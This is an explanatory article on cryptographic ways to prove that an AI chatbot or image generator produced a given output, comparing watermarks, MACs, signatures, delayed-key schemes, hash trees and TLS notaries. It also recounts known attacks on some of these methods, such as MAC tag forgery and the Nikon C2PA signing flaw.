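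Dao and colleagues measured the false alarm rates of many text and image watermarks under 1,000 keys each. For textGrain the average stayed close to 1%, but some keys were well above it. SynthID's operator sets the detection threshold on a sample of unmarked text, and that threshold may not suit other kinds of writing. On Python code, every SynthID key they tried exceeded its target rate. In the worst cases, more than 40% of unmarked items triggered a false alarm. The researchers had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and infer which SynthID detector Google uses, so the companies' own error rates may differ.

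For marks like Aaronson's, where a formula gives the probability that unmarked text would reach a given score, Dao and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold fixes the problem. The operator picks an acceptable false-alarm rate and an acceptable chance of having drawn a bad key, and multiplies them to get the threshold. To stay within 1% overall, it could choose 0.5% for each, which gives 1 in 40,000. A 200-token passage would then need to score about 263 instead of 234, so the detector would miss more marked passages. This fix doesn't work for the version of SynthID that relies on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues recommend against detectors of this second kind wherever a false accusation would do serious harm, such as in a case of suspected cheating at school.

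### A hundred issuers and a hundred keys

The editor with a suspicious text may not know which issuer's detector to use. A match with Claude's key does not show whether the text also matches Gemini's. Hof imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with their own key. A reader who found a post on social media would have to run it through a hundred detectors to check it. Hof could not establish how many such companies exist but thinks there are probably hundreds.

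Checking a text against many detectors also raises the rate of false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of human texts and their mistakes are independent, a text written by a person has a 63% chance of being flagged by at least one of 100 detectors. To bring the overall rate back to 1%, each detector would have to flag only about one human text in 10,000.

The EU's Code of Practice offers three ways to coordinate detectors, according to Hof. A service could route each query to the relevant issuers, but this could send a journalist's unpublished text to dozens of companies. The content could instead carry a readable pointer to the right detector, but if the pointer is in the file's metadata, a screenshot destroys it, just as it destroys a C2PA record. The issuers could also set up a shared detection service, but if it held all the keys, it could forge every issuer's mark, and a leak of those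 keys would discredit all the marks.

Puccetti proposes a central verifier that does not hold the keys. A trusted authority would offer one public page that first checks any signed metadata that came with the text and then passes the text to each participating issuer's own detector. In a less demanding version, several trusted organisations would each run such a page. Puccetti concludes that no marking method can be interoperable unless the issuers cooperate, which they would do voluntarily under the central scheme.

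For now, each issuer decides who may use its detector. Anthropic has opened Claude's, still in private preview, to eligible regulators, police forces, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to some businesses that must check their own output. It says this follows from its commitments under the code. OpenAI says it restricts access to its text detector because of the risk of errors. That detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI mark, not who the user was or what they asked.

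The companies also mark different shares of their output. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide. OpenAI said in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, but that API customers would have to turn the feature on. Open models leave a larger gap in coverage because the software that runs the model adds the mark, and a company that releases a model can't make everyone who downloads it add one.

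### Marks in pictures

A picture has more room for a watermark than a short text does. By 2025 Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames with SynthID-Image. The system uses one neural network to add a faint pattern to a finished picture and another to detect it. Because the system marks pictures after they are generated, Google can use it with any image generator. OpenAI now adds SynthID marks to its images and audio.

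The pattern can also carry a short message, such as the model's identity. Gowal and colleagues report strong results against everyday changes such as compression and resizing at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They call perfect security impossible and say they concentrated on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive. Attackers can use a public detector's answers to improve their forgeries. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as one possible defence, and they describe Google's own checking service as open to trusted testers. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) reports that researchers have also transferred some image marks to other pictures without having the key.

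### Hiding a signature in the words

An issuer could avoid all of these restrictions by using one key to make marks and a separate public key to check them. Fairoze and colleagues designed such a scheme for text by hiding an ordinary digital signature in the model's choice of words.

The model writes an opening passage as usual, and the issuer hashes the passage and signs the hash. The rest of the reply carries the signature, one bit at a time. For each bit, the software has the model propose the next few words and hashes them. If the first bit of the hash matches the signature bit, the software keeps the words. Otherwise, it has the model propose again. This takes two proposals per bit on average, provided that the model has many plausible continuations. A reader's software hashes the same groups of words, collects the bits and checks the signature with the public key.

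Forging a mark for a new opening passage is as hard as forging the signature. The mark also survives copying and pasting, because it is in the words themselves. But the text has to be long. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, or 512 bits, so at one bit per four words it would take up about 2,000 words. A shorter signature would need fewer.

The scheme also loses most of the tolerance for editing that made watermarks attractive. An error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that software can repair damaged ones, can protect the signature from some changes to the words that carry it. But changing a word in the opening passage still makes verification fail, because the passage no longer matches the hash that the issuer signed. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) makes the same criticism of earlier signature-based marks in general.

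### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn used pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without a secret key. The model uses a codeword in place of its random numbers, so the text it writes is correlated with the codeword. Changing some of the words later damages the codeword without destroying it.

A simplified version shows how a detector can still recognise the damaged codeword. The secret key is a list of checks, each of which picks three positions whose bits must add up to an even number. With 1,000 checks, a marked text passes all of them, and an unrelated text passes about 500, give or take 16. If edits flip 10% of the marked text's bits, each check still passes with probability 0.756, so the text passes about 756, which the detector can easily tell from 500.

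Christ and Gunn prove that no efficient observer without the key can distinguish text marked with their method from a model's normal output, assuming some well-studied problems about noisy equations are hard. They also prove that the mark survives a constant proportion of random substitutions and deletions.

In a public-key pseudorandom code, anyone can use the public key to make codewords, but only the owner of the secret key can recognise them. A newspaper needs the reverse, a mark that anyone can recognise but only the issuer can make. Christ and Gunn can also put a signature inside the code so that outsiders can attribute a text to the issuer. The signature is valid only for the exact text, so this public attribution also gives up robustness, as Lin and colleagues note. The issuer can still recognise an edited copy with its secret key, but the newspaper cannot.

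### A signature that tolerates small changes

Under an ordinary signature scheme, any changed text counts as a forgery, so Lin, Shahabi and Song changed the definition of forgery. Their attacker has the public key and can collect any number of marked replies. It succeeds if it produces a text that passes the check but is far from every reply it collected. The check should accept a text that is close to one of those replies, or to part of one. The designer can choose what "close" means. In the scheme they build, two texts are close if they differ in few positions.

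The construction uses a property-preserving hash, which produces a short digest that lets software tell whether two inputs are close. With SHA-256, by contrast, changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated digest. The issuer signs the digest of a passage and publishes the digest with the signature. To check a copy, the software verifies the signature and then uses the digest to test whether the copy is close enough to the original.

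Some of these hashes also show what changed. A toy version for seven-bit messages numbers the positions 1 to 7 and computes the digest as the exclusive-or of the positions that contain a 1. The message 1011000 has ones at positions 1, 3 and 4, so its digest is 6. If somebody flips the bit in position 5, the digest becomes 3, and the exclusive-or of 6 and 3 is 5, the position that changed. The toy gives a wrong answer if two bits change, and anyone can find messages that differ in many bits but have the same digest. A real hash has to handle a set number of changes and make such messages infeasible to find.

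The issuer hides the signed digest in the next stretch of the reply, using an existing method whose hidden bits can survive some edits. Lin and colleagues prove that any standard signature scheme can be turned into a watermark this way. The watermark can't be detected without the keys, survives substitutions, and resists forgery even when anyone can check it.

Recovering the original would help greatly with the painkiller reply. A tolerant check alone, like an ordinary watermark, would still accept a long answer in which the user had changed 10 to 50. With recovery, the editor's software would return the passage the issuer's model wrote, including "10 ml", with a guarantee that nobody could have forged it. The editor could then see the change and decide whether it was a correction or a fraud.

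The proof covers only substitutions. If somebody deletes one word near the beginning, every later word moves up a place, and a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere. This is a serious limit because people often add and remove words when they edit. The reply must also be long enough to hold the digest and the signature in words the model was free to choose, so a six-word answer about a dose is too short.

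### A proof that accompanies the picture

PP-Mark combines a watermark in an image with a separate proof that anyone can check. It is designed for diffusion models, which gradually turn a grid of random noise into a picture.

The issuer hashes the prompt, the model's name, the random seed and the picture's size, then hashes the result with its secret key. The final hash, *b*, determines a pattern of small positive and negative shifts, which the software adds to the starting noise. Anyone who has *b* can reconstruct the pattern. The issuer also publishes a commitment, a short value that prevents it from later changing the shifted noise values at 1,000 sampled positions.

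Its software then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. This proof shows that *b* comes from the issuer's secret key and that the committed values at 32 of the 1,000 positions follow the pattern. A hash that covers the picture's pixels selects the 32 positions, so nobody can attach the proof to a different picture.

To check a picture, the software runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, measures how well that noise matches the pattern, and verifies the proof. In Ko and Kim's tests on two image generators, every marked picture passed the pattern test, with average scores at least five times the threshold.

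Their theorem limits a forger's chance of passing the full check without the issuer's key to (1 − *q*/1000)³², where *q* is the number of sampled positions that break the rules. This leaves aside the risk that somebody breaks the hash function or the proof system. If half of the sampled positions break the rules, the chance is below 1 in 4 billion. If only a tenth do, the limit is about 3.4% for a single attempt with a picture and values that the forger has already fixed. The checker must also know which value of *b* belongs to the issuer, much as a C2PA checker must know whose certificate it is reading.

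Ko and Kim project that the proof takes about 17 seconds to produce, but the issuer needs to produce it only once for each picture. The proof also applies only to exact pixels, which is a more serious limitation. If a newspaper resizes the dosing chart, the new picture fails the full check unless the issuer produces another proof. The pattern test alone takes 0.72 seconds and tolerates common changes such as compression, but it assumes that the issuer added the mark honestly. A dishonest issuer could make a picture pass without having marked it. An editor therefore needs the original file to get strong evidence, and has to trust the issuer if they have only a screenshot.

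## Letting outsiders check without giving them the power to forge

Every method so far that let outsiders check a reply without being able to forge one either used a key pair or relied on the issuer to do the checking. MACs and hash functions are simpler and much faster than key pairs, so designers have tried several ways to use them to convince outsiders too. Suppose the newspaper takes up the painkiller case a year after the chat, with only what the user saved and whatever the issuer published. For each method, the newspaper has to ask whether the user could have made that material alone.

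### Handing over the key

The issuer could give a judge the CCM key once a dispute begins, but the judge still couldn't tell whether the issuer or the user had made the tag, because both had the key. Even if both sides agreed on which tag the issuer had sent, perhaps because an email provider kept a copy, the tag wouldn't prove what the text was, since more than one text can fit the same CCM tag.

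A toy version of CCM's chain shows why. Each block is a number from 0 to 99, and the chain adds blocks instead of taking their exclusive-or. The toy cipher multiplies by 7 and adds 3, and every step keeps only the last two digits. The opening block is 12, which the cipher turns into 87. The genuine reply has blocks 10, 25 and 40. The user knows the rule and wants to change the first block to 50.

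| Step | Genuine reply | Altered reply |
|---|---|---|
| Value after the opening block | 87 | 87 |
| Add the first block and encrypt | + 10 gives 82 | + 50 gives 62 |
| Add the second block and encrypt | + 25 gives 52 | + 25 gives 12 |
| Add the third block | + 40 gives 92 | + 80 gives 92 |
| Encrypt to get the tag | 47 | 47 |

The user runs the chain over 50 and 25, gets 12 instead of 52, and chooses a third block that makes up the difference, so both replies have the tag 47.

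The same trick works on real CCM. Suppose the genuine reply is "Give 10 ml every four hours. Stop at four doses.", which is 48 bytes. The altered reply begins "Give 50 ml every four hours. Ref", which is 32 bytes, and leaves the last 16 bytes open. The length, nonce and associated data are the same for both replies, so the first three blocks are too. The chain's values before the last block are X₅ for the genuine reply and X₅′ for the altered one. The user sets the last block to

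B₅′ = B₅ ⊕ X₅ ⊕ X₅′

and the two chains meet. The tags are identical, and so are the masked tags, because the nonce is the same.

The 16 computed bytes look random, but the user can pass them off as a reference code. Only about one random block in 7 billion consists entirely of letters and digits, so the user has to reword the rest of the reply until one turns up. If a longer reply has 35 places where either of two equally long phrases would fit, it has 34 billion versions, which a laptop can search quickly. The random-looking block can also come earlier in the reply. Ericsson gives a formula for CMAC, a close relative of CCM's chain, that lets someone with the key choose everything before and after one block and then solve for that block.

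In computer code, a comment can hide the odd-looking block. Cryptopals' *Hashing with CBC-MAC*, one of a set of programming exercises about breaking cryptography, gives a short script, its CBC-MAC and the key. The reader has to write a script that runs in a browser, displays a different message and has the same MAC.

### Opening one message with two keys

Someone who has the whole CCM output, not just the tag, is in a better position, because a given key and nonce decrypt it to only one text. But the user might show the judge a different key. An encryption method has key commitment if nobody can make an output that two different keys both decrypt without an error. *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks* (Menda, Len and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attacks showing that CCM lacks this property.

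In their attack, someone starts with a CCM output, a nonce and any key at all, and looks for associated data that makes the tag pass. The attack suits the 28-byte reply from the earlier CCM example, whose 30 bytes of associated data fill most of B₁ and all of B₂. The attacker decrypts the reply with the made-up key, which gives 28 random-looking bytes for B₃ and B₄, and unmasks the tag T. Running the chain forwards from B₀ and B₁ gives X₂. Running it backwards from T, with the cipher's decryption operation D, gives the value that the chain must have before each block:

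X₄ = D(T) ⊕ B₄

X₃ = D(X₄) ⊕ B₃

B₂ = D(X₃) ⊕ X₂

With this B₂, the made-up key passes the check on an output that the issuer really sent.

This does limited damage to a short plain-text reply. The time in the associated data turns into 16 random bytes, which a judge would notice, and the decrypted text is nonsense. For EAX, a method similar to CCM, Menda and colleagues estimate that controlling *m* bits of the text takes about 2ᵐ attempts. If the same holds for CCM, choosing all 28 bytes would take about 2²²⁴ attempts.

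Files are more vulnerable, especially if the person who makes the output plans the deception. *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment*, by Albertini, Duong and colleagues (2022), presents a tool that builds a single GCM output which decrypts to two different working files. GCM is easier to attack in this way than CCM, for which Menda and colleagues left open whether an attacker can find two keys that work with the same nonce and the same associated data. An issuer that wants its encrypted outputs to serve as evidence shouldn't rely on nobody finding such keys.

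### A MAC that fixes the text

HMAC with SHA-256 ties a tag to one text. It hashes the key and the message together, then hashes the key with the result. Even someone who knows the key would need to find a SHA-256 collision to produce a second text with the same tag.

Bhaumik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *The Committing Security of MACs with Applications to Generic Composition*, examined standard MACs for this property and found attacks on most of them, including the CBC-based family. They proved that HMAC is safe if all keys have the same, moderate length. An attacker who computes the hash σ times has at most a 2σ²/2²⁵⁶ chance of finding two different pairs of key and message with the same tag. Even with 2⁸⁰ computations, far more than anyone is likely to attempt, the chance is at most 1 in 2⁹⁵.

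The condition about length is needed because HMAC pads short keys with zeros, so adding a zero byte to the end of a short key doesn't change the tag. HMAC also hashes any key longer than 64 bytes, so a long key and its hash are interchangeable. The issuer can avoid both problems by using only 32-byte keys.

Bhaumik and colleagues also repaired CBC-MAC by changing its last step, so that nobody can make one tag fit two keys. The repaired version still allows one tag to fit two texts under the same key, as in the "Ref" example, so it would not help the judge.

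With HMAC, a judge who has the key and an undisputed tag can establish what the text was. If the tag is in dispute, HMAC gives the judge no advantage over CCM.

### Releasing the key after a delay

If the user doesn't have the key before the issuer publishes it, timing can show who made the tag. Suppose the newspaper records the reply and its HMAC tag on Monday, and the issuer publishes the key on Tuesday. Anyone can forge a tag from Tuesday on, but the user couldn't have forged the one recorded on Monday.

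*Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) applies this idea to broadcasts. A broadcaster can't share one MAC key with its whole audience, since any listener could then impersonate it. Signing every packet would solve this, but according to Perrig and colleagues, public-key methods take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as MACs and similar tools. TESLA therefore uses one ordinary signature at the start and MACs after that.

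1. The sender picks a random last key, K_N, and applies a one-way function F again and again to get all the earlier ones. Each key is F of the next, K_i = F(K_{i+1}), down to K₀.
2. It signs K₀ and publishes it with a timetable that assigns one key to each interval.
3. During interval *i* it tags messages with a MAC key derived from K_i.
4. It releases K_i after a fixed delay of *d* intervals.

Anyone can check a released key by applying F repeatedly until they reach K₀ or a later key they have already checked. Nobody can work out the next key from the last one released, because that would mean reversing F. If a packet carrying a key is lost, the receiver can compute that key from any later one. With ten-second intervals, a chain that lasts a year has 3,153,600 keys, but the sender can store about 22 of them and recompute the rest as needed.

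The receiver must also be sure that a message arrived before its key was released. Suppose intervals last ten seconds and keys are released three intervals later. Interval 41 begins 410 seconds after the start, and the sender releases its key when interval 44 begins, at 440 seconds. A message from interval 41 arrives when the receiver's clock reads 412, and the receiver knows that this clock is at most 5 seconds behind the sender's. The sender's clock therefore reads at most 417, so the key has not been released and the receiver can safely keep the message until the key arrives.

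A forger who waits for the key can't send a fake until the sender's clock reads 440. By then the receiver's clock reads at least 435, so the receiver adds 5 seconds, gets interval 44 or later, and rejects the fake. A slow network may cause the receiver to reject genuine messages, but never to accept a forged one.

The user in the painkiller case knows that the reply came from the issuer, because their software got it in time and later checked the key. The newspaper, seeing the reply a year later, can't tell, because by then K₄₁ has been public for a year and the user could have used it to tag any text. Perrig and colleagues write that a receiver who knows where a message came from "cannot prove this to a third party". The issuer's signature doesn't help, because it covers K₀ and the timetable but none of the messages.

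A time stamp would close this gap. As soon as the reply arrives, the user's software could send a hash of the reply and its tag to a time-stamping authority like those that C2PA uses. If the stamp predates the release of the key, and the user never had the key early, the issuer made the tag. The newspaper would have to trust the authority's clock and signature. The issuer could allow more time to get the stamp by releasing its keys after a day instead of 30 seconds, but then the user's software couldn't check any reply until the next day.

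### Delayed keys in satellite navigation

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, uses TESLA to protect the data that its satellites broadcast, such as their orbits and clock readings. A fake transmitter could otherwise send a receiver false data and lead it to the wrong position. This authentication service became operational on 24 July 2025, after a public trial that began in 2021, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page from the EU's space agency, EUSPA.

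In *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025), satellites release each MAC key for the main navigation data after 30 seconds, and a digital signature protects the root of the key chain. The receiver needs an independent clock accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds. Otherwise, somebody could record the whole signal and replay it later with false data. This design suits satellites, whose signals carry few bits and often get lost.

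TESLA lets a ship's navigator check whether the data is genuine when it is needed. If the shipping company saved its receiver's data and tags for a court case a year later, the tags would add nothing as evidence, because the company could have computed them from the released keys. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits the service by itself to uses where a failure can't endanger human life. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* announces plans to cover more of Galileo's data, as well as data from American GPS satellites.

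### Publishing a hash of the tags

An issuer can also publicly commit to its replies before anyone has a reason to lie. For each reply, it picks a random 32-byte key, computes an HMAC tag of the reply, and gives the user the reply, the key and the tag. Sharing the key is harmless here because the tag only has to commit the issuer to the text. Every hour, the issuer publishes one short hash that covers all of that hour's tags.

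It computes this hash with a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. With four tags the steps are

a = H(*t*₁, *t*₂)

b = H(*t*₃, *t*₄)

root = H(a, b)

The issuer publishes only the root. A user whose reply has the tag *t*₃ also gets *t*₄ and *a*. The newspaper recomputes *t*₃ from the reply and the key, combines it with *t*₄ to get *b*, combines *a* and *b*, and compares the result with the published root. The user needs one extra hash for each level of the tree, which comes to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a million replies an hour.

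To pass off "50 ml" as genuine, the user would have to find another text and key with the same HMAC tag, or another tag that leads to the same root. Both require a collision in the hash function. If the issuer had used CCM tags, the user could have computed a "reference code" that made the altered reply fit the published tag, so the tag would not have been good evidence of what the original reply said.

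A year later, the newspaper can conclude that the issuer listed this reply in that hour, as long as it can find out which root the issuer published then. Other people need to keep copies of the root, because the issuer could replace one that exists only on its own website. In the 1990s the time-stamping company Surety began printing a hash of this kind in *The New York Times* every week, so that anyone who wanted to change the record would have had to change copies of the paper in libraries around the world. Today independent organisations could archive the roots, as several already do for the public logs where certificate authorities record the website certificates they issue.

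Only the issuer should be able to add entries to its list. If users could add their own, an entry would show that a text existed at a certain time but not who wrote it. A time stamp on a saved chat has the same problem, since it proves only that the user had the file on that date.

The issuer might also leave the reply out, so the user's software has to check at the end of the hour that its tag leads to the published root. It also has to compare that root with an independent copy, in case the issuer shows different roots to different people. If the check fails, the user knows at once that something is wrong, but has no evidence against the issuer that a newspaper could use.

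### Signatures made from a hash function

Lamport's scheme from the 1970s signs a bit by revealing one of two secrets, which gives outsiders a proper signature without the number theory behind RSA. To sign a 256-bit digest of a reply, an issuer needs 256 pairs of secrets. If each secret is 32 bytes long, the private key is 512 × 32 = 16,384 bytes. The public key contains the hash of every secret and is the same size. The signature reveals one secret from each pair, so it is 8,192 bytes even for a six-word reply such as "Give 10 ml every four hours."

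The issuer can safely use each set of secrets only once. The digests of two replies differ in about half their bits, so after two signatures the forger knows both secrets in about 128 pairs and can set those bits either way. To sign a new text, the forger has to find a wording whose digest matches the signed ones on the other 128 bits, which is still infeasible. After three signatures, only about 64 bits have to match. After four, only about 32 do, and the forger will find a suitable wording after roughly 4 billion attempts.

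In August 2024 NIST published a standard for SLH-DSA, a scheme that removes this restriction and uses only a hash function. It first shortens the signatures. The signer hashes a secret 15 times in a row and publishes the final value. To sign a digit from 0 to 15, say 3, the signer reveals the value after three hashes. The checker hashes that value 12 more times and compares the result with the published one.

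On its own this would be easy to abuse, since anyone can turn the 3 into a 5 by hashing twice more. The signer therefore also signs a check number that falls as the digits rise, here 15 − 3 = 12. Changing the 3 to a 5 would also require lowering the check number to 10, which means running the hash backwards. In the smallest version of the scheme, a 128-bit value has 32 digits and needs three more for the check number, so the signature reveals 35 values of 16 bytes each, or 560 bytes. Lamport's method would need 2,048 bytes.

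Each of these keys can still sign only once, so SLH-DSA arranges them in hash trees. In the version with the shortest signatures, each tree holds 512 one-time keys, and its root stands for all of them. The trees form seven layers, and each key above the bottom layer signs the root of a different tree in the layer below. This gives 512⁷, or 2⁶³, positions at the bottom. Instead of storing the trees, the signer computes every secret from one short seed and builds only the seven trees it needs for a given signature.

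Each bottom position has a slightly different kind of key, which can safely sign a few messages instead of one. This key has 14 small trees with 4,096 secrets each. The digest of the message determines which bottom position the signer uses and which secret the signer reveals from each tree. Two messages rarely land on the same position, and the key remains secure when they do. The issuer therefore doesn't have to count its messages, unlike with CCM, and can use the same signing key on thousands of servers.

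To check the signature, the newspaper starts from the reply and computes hashes up through the seven layers. The signature is genuine if the last root matches the issuer's 32-byte public key. A year later, the newspaper can draw the same conclusion from it as from any other digital signature. The drawback is that the signature is thousands of bytes long.

An outsider can check an SLH-DSA signature but not an HMAC-SHA256 tag, even though SLH-DSA can run on the same hash function, SHA-256. An SLH-DSA issuer keeps its secrets and publishes only values computed from them, whereas checking an HMAC tag requires the secret key itself. If an issuer gave its RSA private key to a hundred newsrooms, any of them could forge its signatures, just as they could forge its tags if it shared a MAC key, even though RSA is a public-key scheme.

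### Proving what a website sent

All of these methods need the issuer's help, and many issuers attach nothing to their replies. But almost every chat passes through TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, so the user's computer could save the whole encrypted session and give it to the newspaper.

The saved session does contain a digital signature. When a browser connects, the website shows its certificate and signs a record of the opening exchange, in which the two sides agree on temporary keys. The newspaper can check this signature to confirm that somebody connected to the issuer's website. After that, the two computers protect everything they send with shared keys, using a method that TLS 1.3 permits, such as AES-CCM. The signature doesn't cover the chat, so the user could alter the reply and tag it again with the saved keys.

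TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, which Fan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, avoid this problem by keeping half of the key from the user. A second computer, the notary, joins the user's side of the connection. Both work roughly as follows.

1. The user's software and the notary go through the opening exchange together. Each ends up with one half of the key that the website will use for its tags, and the website sees what looks like a normal browser.
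2. The website sends its reply, encrypted and tagged as usual.
3. The user's software sends the notary a hash that commits it to the encrypted reply, the tag and its own half of the key.
4. Only then does the notary reveal its half, and the user's software can check the tag.
5. The notary signs a statement that names the website and contains the hash.

The user couldn't have made a tag for a different reply before step 3 because they had only half the key, and they can't change the reply afterwards because the hash would no longer match. The user then gives the newspaper the notary's statement and the data that was hashed. When the session uses GCM, DECO makes the user commit to their half of the key as well as the reply, because otherwise the attack that broke Facebook's abuse reports would work here too.

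This method works without the issuer's consent, and it can also cover past conversations. If the issuer keeps the user's old chats, the user can reopen the painkiller conversation a month later with a notary present, and the notary can certify what the issuer's website showed. It doesn't work if the issuer has deleted the chat, which a company expecting trouble might do.

The newspaper has to trust the notary, because a notary that secretly gave the user its half of the key before step 3 would let the user forge anything. The newspaper can reduce this risk by asking the user to load the conversation three times, with a different notary each time, so that a forgery would need the help of all three. The newspaper could also act as the notary itself. It would then be certain of the reply, but its readers would have to trust that the newspaper and the user had not made it up together.

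### Could the user have made it alone?

| What the user shows a year later | Could the user have made it alone? | What else the newspaper relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A CCM or HMAC tag and the key | Yes | Nothing available would settle it |
| A TESLA tag | Yes, since the issuer released the key | A time stamp from before the release would settle it |
| An HMAC tag that leads to a published root | No | Independent copies of what the issuer published |
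| A Lamport or SLH-DSA signature | No | Knowing which public key is the issuer's |
| A saved TLS session | Yes | Nothing available would settle it |
| A TLS session with a notary | No | The notary's honesty |

Each method that works depends on a signature, on something the issuer published earlier, or on a party the newspaper trusts. One of these is needed because evidence that the user could have produced alone would look the same whether or not the chatbot gave the reply, so its likelihood ratio would be 1. The evidence must therefore contain something the user could not have produced. It might depend on a secret the user never had, and a signature lets a stranger recognise this without knowing the secret. It might date from before the user could have made it, provided someone recorded the date. Or someone else might vouch for it.

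These three kinds of support overlap a good deal. A Lamport public key is a list of hashes that the issuer published earlier, and a certificate authority usually vouches for whose key it is. The court test with ten unrelated customers, which would show whether a company had handed over its real MAC key, involves no signature or earlier publication. It still depends on trust, because it works only if the ten customers are honest.

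A newspaper can, however, check a reply without a signature, a public record or anyone else's word if it shares a secret key with the issuer. Suppose an issuer agrees on a separate MAC key with each of a hundred newsrooms and attaches an 8-byte tag for each newsroom to every reply, 800 bytes in all. The user has none of the keys and so can't forge any of the tags. If the tag for the newspaper's key is valid, the newspaper knows that the issuer made it, because only the two of them have that key and the newspaper didn't make the tag itself.

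But readers then have to trust the newspaper, because they have no key and the newspaper could have made the tag itself. The user can't check the tags either, so an issuer that expected trouble could attach random bytes in place of the newsrooms' tags, and the user would find out only when the newspaper rejected the story.

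## What a valid signature leaves open, and what it costs

A user's software can check a signature as soon as an AI's reply arrives. But a valid signature shows only that somebody used a particular key to sign a particular statement. Somebody may have tricked the signer or stolen the key, or the statement may leave something out.

### The camera that signed a flying pug

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera attach a signed C2PA record to its photographs, through a service that Nikon (2025) said "increases the credibility of images". Nikon suspended the service nine days later. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), the likely reason was the camera's multiple exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. A photographer, Adam Horshack, had found that this mode could merge signed and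 unsigned photos into a single signed file.

Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture without stealing a key or breaking the signature scheme. He had an AI system draw a pug flying an aeroplane, converted the picture to Nikon's own file format, and used a second Z6III without the signing service to graft it into a genuine camera file. When he took a multiple exposure with his signing camera, it signed an exact digital copy of the AI picture, as described in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

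Nikon responded by revoking every certificate it had issued for the service. This also hurt honest photographers, because Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Revocation was necessary because suspending the service had not stopped cameras from signing. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing pictures.

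Revocation works only if people check for it. C2PA makes that check optional to protect privacy, and Horshack found that the available tools skipped it by default. When he turned the check on, his pictures failed verification. He asked the developers of c2patool, a free checker, to change the default. An editor with a lot at stake should make sure the check is on.

An AI company could make a similar mistake by signing whole conversations. Customers who use a model through its API can often insert earlier answers that the model never gave, and the signature would cover those too. The company should sign only the text its model has just written and label everything else as supplied by the customer.

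### A record that leaves out the AI

A signer can also mislead people without defeating any automated check. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a signed record and a watermark disagree. They generated 500 pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion XL and added a 256-bit watermark to each with Meta's Pixel Seal. Their detector counted the watermark as present if it recovered at least 75% of the bits. An unmarked picture should match about half the bits by chance. If each bit were a coin toss, fewer than one unmarked picture in a thousand trillion would reach 75%.

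They then signed the same marked pictures with two different records. The honest record listed the action as "created" and gave the standard value for AI-generated media. The misleading one listed the action as "edited", named the program PhotoEditor/2.0, and left out the field that discloses AI. The C2PA specification doesn't require that field, according to Nemecek and colleagues, and both records passed the cryptographic checks. When they uploaded one of the pictures to the public Content Credentials Verify site, the site displayed it as AI-generated with the honest record and as human-edited with the misleading one. The researchers had made their own certificate, so the site warned in both cases that it didn't recognise the issuer, but it gave no other warning. A forger with a certificate from a recognised authority would not trigger that warning.

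Nemecek and colleagues propose reading the record and the watermark together.

| Valid signed record? | AI watermark found? | What the joint check concludes |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence either way |
| No | Yes | AI-made, with no record to confirm or contradict it |
| Yes | No | The record is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, and it doesn't disclose AI | Yes | The two contradict each other |

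The joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, which were the 500 pictures in seven conditions: unmarked, marked without a record, marked with each of the two records, and marked with the misleading record after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. The most damaged picture kept 90% of its watermark bits.

The perfect score depended a good deal on the experiment's conditions. The researchers knew which watermark to look for and had its detector, whereas an editor would need detectors from every company whose model might have made the picture. Nobody tried to remove the watermark either. If a forger removed it, only the misleading record would remain, and the joint check would find no contradiction. A forger could also copy an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph, making an honest photographer's record look false. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to investigate,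 but it doesn't show which of the two signals is wrong.

### How sure a checker can be

A false statement passes the check if the forger breaks the signature scheme, steals the key, tricks the signer's machine as Horshack did, or gets an authority to certify the wrong key. When each of these is unlikely, the total chance of forgery is roughly the sum of their chances and depends mostly on the largest. The chance of breaking a good scheme might be 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹, and every other route is vastly more likely.

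Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, write the likelihood-ratio update with probabilities instead of odds. If *P* is the editor's belief before the check and Λ is the ratio, the belief afterwards is

Λ*P* ÷ (Λ*P* + 1 − *P*)

As before, Λ is 1 divided by the chance that a forger could obtain a valid signature.

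| Chance that a forger could obtain a valid signature | Belief of an editor who started at 10% | Belief of an editor who started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.99% |

A stronger signature scheme would not change any figure in this table. If the chance of theft is 1 in 10,000, cutting the chance of a mathematical break from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to 1 in 2²⁵⁶ changes the total by less than one part in 10³⁴.

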